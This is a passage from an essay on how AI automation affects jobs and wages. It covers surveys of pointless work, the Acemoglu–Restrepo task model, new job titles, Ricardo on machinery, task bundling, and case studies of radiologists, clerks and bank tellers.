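Competition can always create more work, because if one side in a lawsuit hires a second lawyer, the other side has a reason to hire one too. But neither side needs the lawyers to be human. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell includes legal services, marketing and cybersecurity among his "contest goods" and treats them as things that machines could supply. Spending on them may stay high, with the money going to the owners of the machines. It could also fall, because if both sides in a lawsuit can have a million hours of AI work, the strength of the evidence may decide the case, and further spending would be useless.

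People who have to beat machines in a contest are also worse placed than people who work alongside them. A human gardener can make a garden pleasant even if a robot down the road makes a better one, but clients have no reason to hire a human lawyer who loses every case to an AI.

### What workers say about their own jobs

Graeber held that employees are the best judges of whether their jobs have any value, so surveys are a fair test of his theory. In an early survey in 2015, the polling company YouGov asked British workers about their contribution to the world. It asked Americans the same question for *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015). The Dutch economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent used an international survey and later corrected some coding errors, as they explain in *Corrigendum*. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Soffia, Wood and Burchell analysed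 surveys of working conditions across Europe. The sociologist Simon Walo used American data from 2015 for a study described in the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Working adults in Britain, 2015 | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% no, 50% yes, 13% unsure |
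| YouGov | Workers in the United States, 2015 | The same | 24% no, 63% yes |
| Dur and Van Lent | Workers in several dozen countries, 2015 | Whether the job is useful to society | About 8% no, 17% unsure |
| Soffia and colleagues | Workers across Europe, 2005–2015 | "I have the feeling of doing useful work" | About 5% "rarely" or "never" |
| Walo's study, via the University of Zurich | 1,811 workers in the United States, 2015 | The feeling of doing useful work and of having a positive impact on community and society | 19% "rarely" or "never" |

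The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, and most of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than a difference between Britain and the rest of Europe. A man who fits kitchens may be sure that his work is useful and still tell a pollster that he makes no meaningful contribution to the world. The figure also depends on whether it includes people who are unsure. Goldberg reports from the Dutch study that a quarter of workers in rich countries see their jobs as potentially pointless, but about two-thirds of that quarter were only unsure.

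Later British polls also give different figures. Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless'* gives 33% of 5,889 people for much the same question. Another poll by YouGov asked whether people found their jobs meaningful, and 26% said they did not, though only 9% called their job "not meaningful at all".

Soffia and colleagues tested several predictions of Graeber's theory and found little support for any of them. The share of Europeans who felt useless was small and had been falling, although his theory predicted growth. The researchers prefer an explanation based on Marx's idea of alienation, in which people feel useless because of how their work is organised and how managers treat them. The Dutch study is less useful for judging the trend because one of its coding errors affected the 1989 figures and its remark about change over time had to be removed, but its 2015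 results still hold.

Walo's results give Graeber more support. When he compared people whose jobs were equally routine, gave them equal freedom and had equally good managers, workers in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, and managers and office assistants were between 1.6 and 1.9 times as likely. So Graeber may have been right about which jobs feel pointless while greatly overestimating how many there are. But in the later YouGov poll, people who found their jobs meaningless tended to do manual, casual or low-grade work rather than the corporate jobs he had in mind.

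These surveys measure how useful people feel their jobs are, and people can be wrong about that. The compliance adviser may feel useless because she never meets a lorry driver, and Turner's fundraiser feels useful although her work cancels out. Still, the surveys don't support the claim that most jobs are pointless. In none of them did a majority describe their own jobs that way, and the one that came closest asked about the whole world.

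### A dilemma for made-up jobs

Made-up jobs would give people only limited protection from AI. If a job is useful, AGI could do it too, and people would keep it only if buyers wanted a person or people were still cheaper than machines. If the job does nothing useful, there is no output for AI to take over, but the job lasts only as long as someone with money wants it for another reason, such as rules, loyalty or rank.

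Rules can preserve a job for a long time, since a law that requires a human signature applies however good the software is. But many rules that create work apply only to firms with employees, like the tax rules that the payroll adviser follows. A rule that exists mainly to protect jobs lasts only as long as voters support it.

Loyalty protects individual workers more than the positions they hold. An owner may keep a bookkeeper who has been with the firm for thirty years, even though software now does the work, but is unlikely to hire a young bookkeeper out of loyalty. The arrangement may also end when the owner retires or has a bad year.

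Showing rank looks like the most durable of these reasons to employ people, but people can also show rank without employing anyone. Godin predicts that managers will soon gain more status from a small workforce than from a large one, as the idea spreads that companies carry too much "ballast". Trammell argues in the Forethought essay that the rich can compete by owning sports teams, racehorses or a space company instead of paying for an entourage.

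Wang, the engineer whose project was never going to launch, was more pessimistic than either of them about pointless work. He told Goldberg that if AI took it over, engineers would only get more creative about chasing promotions, and he feared that this was "one problem you can't automate". He may be right that they will keep chasing promotions. But a manager who wants a big, useless project for a promotion case could now give it to a team of AI agents, and nobody knows yet whether that would impress the promotion committee as much as managing forty people would.

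## How automation removes tasks and new ones appear

People keep a useful job only while they are the cheapest way to get its tasks done. Economists often analyse automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which follows tasks instead of jobs. In the model, making any product takes many tasks, and employers give each one to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

To deliver flour, for example, somebody or something has to drive the lorry, plan the route and keep the accounts. If self-driving software becomes cheaper than a driver, the driver's pay goes to the owner of the software instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the displacement effect, and it can be fast. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the US telephone network, installed mechanical switching city by city. The number of operators in a city typically fell by 50–80%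 within a decade (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*).

Two other effects help workers. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper delivery leaves customers with money to spend on more flour or on something else, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do more cheaply than machines, such as steering a driverless lorry by remote link when it gets stuck. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that such tasks always raise both labour demand and the labour share. The productivity effect may be too small to make up for the labour demand lost to displacement.

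### A worked example

In the simplest version of the model, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, people do 60 of them, and output is $100,000 per worker. The average wage is $60,000. AI then takes over 20 of the 60 tasks. If output stayed the same, the average wage would fall to $40,000. To keep it at $60,000, output per worker has to reach $150,000, a rise of 50%. New tasks reduce the rise that workers need, but only if people get them:

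| What happens | Tasks people do | Labour share | Output rise needed to hold wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 of 100 | 60% | None |
| AI takes 20 tasks | 40 of 100 | 40% | 50% |
| AI takes 20, and people get 15 new ones | 55 of 115 | 48% | About 25% |
| AI takes 20, and also gets the 15 new ones | 40 of 115 | 35% | More than 70% |
| AI takes 20, and people get 50 new ones | 90 of 150 | 60% | None |

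It takes 50 new tasks to make up fully for the loss of 20, because each new task also lengthens the list.

Whether output rises enough to keep wages from falling depends on how much cheaper AI is than a person. Suppose total output is a geometric average of the amounts done in each task, and the machines already doing the other 40 tasks do the same amount as before. The same workforce now does 40 tasks instead of 60, so each gets one and a half times as much labour. If AI is only just cheaper than a person, it will do about one and a half times as much of its 20 tasks as people used to. Output per worker then rises to about $127,500, and the average wage falls to $51,000. For wages to hold, AI has to do about 3.4 times as much of those tasks as people did, which means doing them for less than half of what a person would cost.

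So in this economy a mediocre AI is worse for workers than an excellent one, as long as there are 40 tasks that neither can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technology for automation that replaces people without saving much.

The speed of automation also matters. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, it takes about twenty years to rise by 50%. Wages could end up where they started if AI took over the 20 tasks across two decades, but if it did so in five years, they might take another fifteen to recover. Real buyers also don't spend equally on every task. Spending often moves towards whatever stays expensive, which can leave people with a larger share of income than the number of tasks they still do would suggest.

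For much of the twentieth century the labour share was roughly constant, so displacement and reinstatement must have been close to balance. Since the early 2000s it has fallen in many rich countries, and in the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of the original share. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data for the three decades before 2019 and attributed slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the flow of tasks from these data because no agency records it.

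*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear or about 60% if they fully balance automation. The user chooses how strongly new tasks offset automation, so the simulation doesn't predict which outcome to expect. In the simulation, output is somewhat lower when workers are paid more, because they spend more of their income than owners of capital do, which leaves less for investment.

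### What job titles reveal

New tasks are hard to count, but new job titles are easier to track. Americans describe their work to the Census Bureau in their own words, and its coders classify the answers using an index of some 30,000 titles. When coders repeatedly find a title they can't classify, the Bureau may add it. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared editions of this index from 1930 to 2018 to find new titles, excluding rewordings of existing ones. They did not count "Software applications developer", for instance, because "Software developer" was already there.

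The additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, wind turbine technician in 2010 and drama therapist in 2018. Some titles were added late, such as "Sommelier", which entered the index in 2010, long after restaurants began employing sommeliers. Many of the new titles describe an old activity that has become more specialised or more popular, such as nail care ("Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000).

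Autor and colleagues estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. This is probably the best statistic for the idea that people keep inventing jobs, but it relies on an assumption. The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers held them.

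In a 2026 study, Autor and colleagues counted workers in new jobs directly, using what individuals wrote in confidential surveys. In 2011–2023, 18.3% of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The direct count is cautious, since it treats doubtful matches as old work, and it covers a shorter period than the 60% figure. Autor and colleagues think the older method may work better over long periods, because new occupations take time to fill. Even so, the true share since 1940 is probably below 60%.

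The 2024 study also examined where new work comes from by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. Patents that resembled the tasks workers do, such as one from 1976 for automatic mail processing, counted as automation. Patents that resembled what an occupation produces, such as one from 1999 for strengthening fingernails, counted as augmentation, meaning that they could make the occupation's output better or more varied. New job titles appeared in the occupations that had augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected.

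Across eight decades of patents, the inventions that predicted new work were different from those that replaced workers, although both kinds tended to appear in the same occupations. An economy could therefore automate a great deal and gain little new work if inventors concentrated on replacing people. This complicates a common defence of automation, that it can create jobs directly. Noahpinion gives the example of power looms, which replaced weavers but needed technicians and engineers.

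The balance has shifted toward automation since 1980. According to Autor and colleagues, an occupation with 10% more exposure to automation patents lost about 0.5 percentage points of employment growth per decade between 1980 and 2018. Their estimate for 1940–1980 is 0.3 points, too imprecise to rule out zero. The gain from augmentation fell from about 0.5 points in the earlier period to 0.3 in the later one. The researchers warn that their measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

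They are more confident about where the new work went. Before 1980, much of it was middle-paid work in factories and offices. Afterwards it moved to well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid services. For workers without a degree, new jobs in personal and health services mostly made up for the loss of new middle-paid work, but these jobs usually pay less.

### Losses first, gains later

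New work can also be slow to show up in the statistics. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, studied American firms during the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, brand-new employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million a year on net. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a firm cannot shrink before it has hired anyone. But the new firms' contribution lasted, and by 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on US payrolls.

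Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, then simulated an AI transition. If AI's efficiency jumps overnight, hired hours fall by 4.6% immediately and recover later as firms expand and new products reach the market. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. This supports the point about speed and is a good reason not to judge a transition by its first layoffs. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because every product in their model needs some hired hours of maintenance, however good the AI becomes.

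### The lump-of-labour fallacy

In 1891 the British economist David Schloss gave the name "theory of the Lump of Labour" to the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so whatever one worker does leaves less for the others. Economists have used the term ever since to argue against people who worry that machines will leave them less work.

US farming is the standard counterexample to the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. Around 1900, about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. If the idea were right, tractors would have left more than a third of workers unemployed. Instead, people moved to factories, then to offices and hospitals, while farm output almost tripled.

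David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, applied the same reasoning to AI in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (May 2026). George accepts that the price of thinking is collapsing and that some jobs will disappear, but he argues that when a powerful input gets cheap, people find new uses for it and the economy grows. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their average pay has risen from 87% to 99% of the average for all workers, and those who left found other jobs.

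George admits that demand for some products runs out, since few households want a third car. But he thinks it absurd to suppose we are near the limit of our demand for thinking, with so much left to do in robotics, space and biotech. He argues that the prediction of a job apocalypse holds only if human wants stop growing just as intelligence gets cheap.

George is right that people's wants will not stay fixed, but like Altman he assumes that people will do the work of satisfying them. In the example with 115 tasks, the amount of work grew, and if output had risen by 20%, the average worker would still have been about 4% worse off. George's example of cheap energy shows the problem with this assumption. As he says, fossil fuels put whalers and woodchoppers out of business and led to plastics. People wanted far more energy than before, but they bought it from other suppliers.

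Autor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 study. They say the case against the lump of labour rests on the assumption that richer consumers always want more, and they call that case "not as ironclad as it may appear". Labour demand keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share is constant, and that share falls when machines take over tasks faster than new ones appear for people.

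### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machinery was good for every class. He reasoned that if a machine put stocking makers out of work, the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ them making something else. There would always be something else to make because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much, but their desire for comforts and ornaments has no limit. George made a similar case two centuries later.

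In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now concluded that replacing people with machines is often very bad for workers. His view of people's wants had not changed, but he had realised that the money to hire workers might not be there.

His example is a capitalist who has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces their wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. But he spends £2,000 on himself as usual, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages, down from £13,000. From then on the machine and a smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, enough to cover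 those wages and the same £2,000 profit.

Ricardo therefore thought that workers who feared machinery were reasoning correctly, but he did not want governments to discourage it. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually, and that the higher profits lead to savings that later employ people again. If one country discouraged machinery, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital invested in machines at home would create at least some work, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

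For a long time many economists thought Ricardo had made a mistake. Nobel laureate Paul Samuelson defended him in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) and *Ricardo Was Right!* (1989). Samuelson used an example with robots to show that a profitable invention can lower wages and even total output. The fall in output depends on Ricardo's assumption that population shrinks when wages drop below what people need to live on, which doesn't describe modern countries well. Wages can fall even without that assumption.

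Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson think the textile industry probably changed Ricardo's mind. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they point out that cotton became one of Britain's largest industries while weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades. They conclude that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough hiring in related industries, and that even then workers may need bargaining power to get their share.

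### Who learns the new tasks first

Korinek argues that the creation of new jobs is a historical pattern, not a law. Forecasters looking at the next few years would be foolish to ignore a pattern with two centuries of evidence behind it, but nothing guarantees that it will continue once machines, like people, can learn new kinds of work.

Ricardo considered a farmer who employs a hundred men and discovers that the food fifty of them eat could feed horses that would produce more than those men do. The horses replace the men, who have to look for work in manufacturing or as servants. A century later tractors replaced the horses, and nobody found new tasks that a horse could do more cheaply than a machine. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that the same could happen to human workers.

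People did better than horses because they could learn. So new tasks protect wages only if people can learn them faster or more cheaply than AI does. Suppose three new tasks appear every year, and people do each one for twenty years before machines take it over. At any time, people are doing 60 of these tasks. If machines take over each task after two years instead, people are doing six. To get back to 60, the economy would have to produce new tasks ten times as fast. AI might speed up invention that much, but it would presumably also be better at learning the new tasks.

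People could keep some tasks that AI is able to learn, because automating them would cost too much. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train a person for a new task and $10 million to develop specialised software for it, and the running costs are then the same. If the task needs 200 workers, training them costs $4 million, so people get the work. If it needs 5,000, training costs $100 million and software is cheaper. People would therefore keep many small, odd or local tasks, and an economy can contain a lot of those. A general AI that can learn a task from a page of instructions would remove most of this cost advantage, though less of it for physical work and for tasks that nobody has written down.

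New work also pays more when few people can do it. In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues compared workers of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers whose job titles had entered the index since 2000 earned about 5% more than those in titles that existed by 1970. The premium was less than 2% for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and there was none for titles from the 1970s. The researchers can't rule out that the newest titles simply pay better, but the pattern fits their explanation that the premium fades as more people acquire the skill. If AI learned the skill before people did, workers might never get the premium.

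In the model, a fall in wages partly corrects itself, because lower wages make it more profitable to invent new tasks for people and less profitable to replace them. Autor and colleagues point out that this effect is hard to measure, so nobody knows how strongly inventors respond, and even a strong response would come only after wages had fallen.

Some of the tasks that AI has created so far have gone to people. In a Census Bureau survey that Noahpinion cites, 11% of firms using AI said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing, and 10% said it had taken over a task from an employee. Software engineers now spend more of their time deciding what to ask AI for and checking the result. Noahpinion expects that people will always have work keeping AI agents on track, because more independent agents will be less reliable from a human point of view. That may be right about setting goals, which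 somebody has to do, but much of the checking is comparing a result with an instruction, which AI can also learn to do.

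## Why a job can outlast the automation of most of its tasks

The tasks in a job are usually connected, but the task model treats them as independent. Radiology became the standard example because Geoffrey Hinton was so sure in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review, he compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

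Ten years later, some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average that year, 48% more than in 2015.

Economists have several explanations for how a job can do well while machines take over parts of it. The tasks may be expensive to separate, automation may make the remaining tasks more valuable, or the job may become harder to qualify for. These explanations apply only if the job still has at least one task that AI does not do.

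### Tasks that are expensive to separate

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, the economists Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) describe a job as a bundle of tasks and argue that AI's effect depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest. In a weak bundle, separation is cheap, so AI takes over the task and the worker's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, it is expensive, so AI helps with the task and the worker keeps doing the whole job.

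A customer service agent might spend twelve minutes on a typical call, nine on routine questions that AI could answer at almost no cost and three on a delicate complaint that AI would handle badly. If handovers between her and the AI take ten minutes of her time, splitting the call takes her thirteen minutes and saves nothing, so the bundle is strong. If better software cuts the handovers to four minutes, splitting the call takes her only seven, and the company will split it.

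The agents don't necessarily lose their jobs at that point. The company needs 42% less of their time per call, but it can keep them all if cheaper service brings in 71% more calls. In the model, AI starts to replace people in weak bundles only once demand is inelastic enough, meaning a lower price no longer attracts enough extra customers.

*The task is not the job*, a post on Garicano's blog Silicon Continent, describes what holds a job's tasks together. Often nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. At a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years, a senior manager told Wu that constantly switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. Doing one task can also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And when a person and a machine produce something together,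 it is hard to tell which of them made a mistake, but banks and regulators want somebody to be accountable for it.

Garicano thinks this is why accountants have fared better than bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability of automation for accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow by 5% by 2034. Over the same period it expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, and software can do each of these tasks separately. An accountant works out how tax law applies to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

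The need to hold someone responsible for mistakes protects jobs less than it seems to, because a company can accept liability instead. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor reading them. According to Works in Progress, the company promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the software's mistakes if they have used it exactly as its label directs.

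Time-consuming handovers can also put the worker at a disadvantage. They protected the customer service agent because AI could not deal with the complaint. If AI learns to handle complaints almost as well as she does, the company won't spend ten minutes on handovers so that she can do three minutes of slightly better work. When tasks are strongly bundled, whoever can do all of them has the advantage, and so far that has usually been a person.

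Garicano worries more about jobs being split up than about automation, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of his July 2026 talk on *Messy Jobs*, the book he wrote with Li and Wu. If coordinating and handing over tasks becomes easy enough, only "shells of jobs" remain, many more people can do them, and the extra pay that workers earned for doing the whole job collapses. He still expects most careers to be in jobs that combine thinking with social and physical tasks.

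A strong bundle can save the top job while eliminating the less expert one beneath it, according to the economist Joshua Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026). If software reconciles the ledgers instead of a clerk, the accountant who uses them still has a strong bundle, but the clerk may have no job.

It is also unclear whether the surviving jobs will be broader or narrower. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a trade-off between the skill that broad jobs require and the coordination that narrow jobs require. AI that lowers the skill a job needs makes it cheaper to combine several tasks in one job. But it also makes it cheaper to pay someone to wait during a handover, which weakens one of the reasons for combining tasks.

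### The tenth hour

Automating most of a job can also make the rest of it more valuable. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which every step has to go right. He named it after the O-ring, the faulty seal that caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In its model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together to give the quality of the product, so one useless step makes the whole product worthless. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, she can spend longer on the others.

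Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, each hour spent on a task adds 1 to its quality, and the product's quality is the ten task qualities multiplied together. If she spends an hour on each task, the product's quality is 1. If a machine does nine of the tasks at quality θ, she can spend all ten hours on the last one and raise its quality to 10, so the product's quality is 10 × θ⁹. A machine as good as she is (θ = 1) raises the product's quality tenfold. One that is 90% as good raises it almost fourfold, one that is 77% as good leaves it about the same, and one that is 70% as good lowers it by 60%.

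If a machine does k of a job's n tasks, each at quality θ, a worker with h hours produces work of quality θᵏ × (h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, compared with (h/n)ⁿ when she does every task herself. This formula overstates the benefit of her extra time per task, since few tasks get ten times better with ten times the attention. More often she would use the spare time to serve more customers, and then her job depends on how many more customers there are.

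A full survey of an old house might take ten hours, one in the house and nine checking records, studying photographs and writing the report. At $50 an hour, a survey costs $500, and 100 surveyors each complete one a day. AI then does the nine hours of desk work for $50, and the price falls to $100. The table shows what happens if buyers order four times as many surveys each time the price halves, and what happens if they order only about 40% more.

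| Who does the work | Price | Price-sensitive buyers | Less sensitive buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all ten hours | $500 | 100 surveys a day, 100 surveyors | 100 surveys a day, 100 surveyors |
| AI does nine hours | $100 | 2,500 surveys, 250 surveyors | 224 surveys, 22 surveyors |
| AI does all ten | About $56 | 8,100 surveys, no surveyors | 300 surveys, no surveyors |

With price-sensitive buyers, automating nine-tenths of the job creates work for two and a half times as many surveyors, and their pay rises until enough new ones have trained. With the others, 78 of the 100 lose their jobs. (House surveys probably belong in the right-hand column, since few people want a survey of a house they aren't thinking of buying.)

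The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses the rule that employment grows if demand rises more than in proportion to the fall in price. Here demand has to rise further than that, because half of the new price pays for the AI. If sales rose only fivefold when the price fell to a fifth, there would be work for 50 surveyors.

If a drone then takes over the hour in the house, no surveyors are left in either column. Surveys are cheaper than ever, and buyers order more of them than ever. Price-sensitive demand more than doubled employment when AI did nine of the ten hours, but it creates no work for surveyors once all ten are automated.

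The incentive to automate the last task also grows. At the start, buyers across the whole market paid $5,000 a day for each of the ten hours. Once AI does the other nine, price-sensitive buyers pay surveyors $125,000 a day for the remaining one.

Imas makes a similar point about employers. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to do it when that task is the last one left, because it can then stop paying the worker. He therefore worries more about America's roughly 3 million truck drivers than about management consultants, because long-haul drivers mostly do one thing. Consultants score high on measures of exposure, which count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb agree that such measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. One of Imas's readers drew the gloomier conclusion that a worker whose tasks depend on each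 other becomes more and more valuable, then suddenly stops being valuable.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the slow steps weak links. Their preliminary estimates show machines' productivity at a given task growing at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The weak links keep this from causing explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

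Until then, people who do the slow tasks can benefit from being scarce. In one example from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

It matters which tasks AI takes as well as how many. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of American clerk who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. The pay in the table is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

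| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, the easy parts of a bookkeeper's job. The clerks who remained had to sort out discrepancies and solve problems, which fewer people could do. Computers took over the hard parts of an inventory clerk's job, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. That left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people took the jobs and pay fell.

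The explanation depends on Autor and Thompson's assumption that tasks are bundled, meaning a worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can apply. The same task can be hard relative to the rest of one job and easy relative to the rest of another. Proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but a side task for a professor, so software that proofreads lowers the expertise required of editorial assistants and raises it for professors.

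Autor and Thompson tested this beyond two occupations by comparing official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a particular field. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ, its pay rose by about 18%. Employment tended to fall in occupations that became more expert and rise in those that became less so.

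The wider comparison is better evidence than the example of the clerks, because the changes in clerks' job numbers could have other explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may have declined because businesses need a limited amount of bookkeeping. Warehouses also grew with online shopping, which would have created jobs for inventory clerks whatever happened to their tasks.

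A rise in average pay can also hide losses. The 39% increase for bookkeepers compares people who had the job in 1980 with people who had it in 2018, so it leaves out anyone who could no longer get it. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model how automation affects individual workers' pay. When a machine takes over a task, the remaining tasks count for more, so the effect on each worker's pay depends on how good she is at those tasks. The pay of a clerk who was quick at arithmetic but poor at solving problems could fall even as average pay rose.

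Automation's effect on an occupation can change direction over time. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first automated the mental work in warehouse jobs. In 2013 an undercover warehouse worker complained, "we are machines, we are robots". Amazon now wants robots to do the physical work as well, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

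Workers earn a premium for their expertise only while some remaining task needs a human expert. For decades people had an advantage in tasks they could do but not explain, such as recognising a face, because programmers had to spell out every step for a computer. AI learns such tasks from examples. Autor and Thompson point to chess and the board game Go, where teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved and human partners no longer helped. They suspect that customer service may be going the same way, which would hurt the agents in Hangzhou.

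### Radiology after ten years

Radiologists have also kept their jobs partly because AI hasn't been good enough to read scans alone. Mousa found that most tools on sale in 2025 looked for one condition in one type of image. A tool's performance could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that detection tools can even slow down radiologists, who have to check which findings are real. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one has a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

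Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would have to do 56% more scans to keep all their radiologists busy.

A reader of the article objected that the other 64% includes teaching, procedures radiologists perform themselves, and meals. The objection has some merit. According to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026), half of American radiologists did no such procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008. For a radiologist who spends 60% of the day on images, the number of scans would have to increase two and a half times.

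Demand for scans has kept up with a big jump in radiologists' productivity before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. The typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38, so doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Hospitals are still short of capacity, and a market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) found that they buy AI to handle more scans, not to replace the people who read them.

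AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, disputes this, and his hospitals would save money if he were right. But if radiologists still read every scan because the rules require it, changing the rules could quickly reduce the need for them.

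Radiologists' pay could also stop rising. So far AI has mostly taken over tedious tasks, such as finding lung nodules, and left the difficult diagnoses to radiologists, much as accounting software took over bookkeepers' routine work and left them the harder parts. Autor and Thompson think doctors' pay may fall once AI can make the difficult diagnoses too, because nurse practitioners could then do work that only doctors do now, if regulators let them. Patients in places that struggle to attract specialists would benefit.

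### Translators and bank tellers

Translators have fewer other tasks to fall back on. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists translation among the skills with an uncertain future. Its *How not to lose your job to AI* cites an analysis that found AI had reduced demand for translators, although their total number was still rising, perhaps because of general economic growth.

Bank tellers are often cited as an example of automation creating jobs. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the average American branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers kept rising until 2008. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

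Then customers moved to online banking, and the number of tellers has been falling since. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but online banking removed most people's reason to visit a branch. Tellers could still talk to customers better than any machine of the time, but fewer customers came in.

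## Wages when AI can do every task

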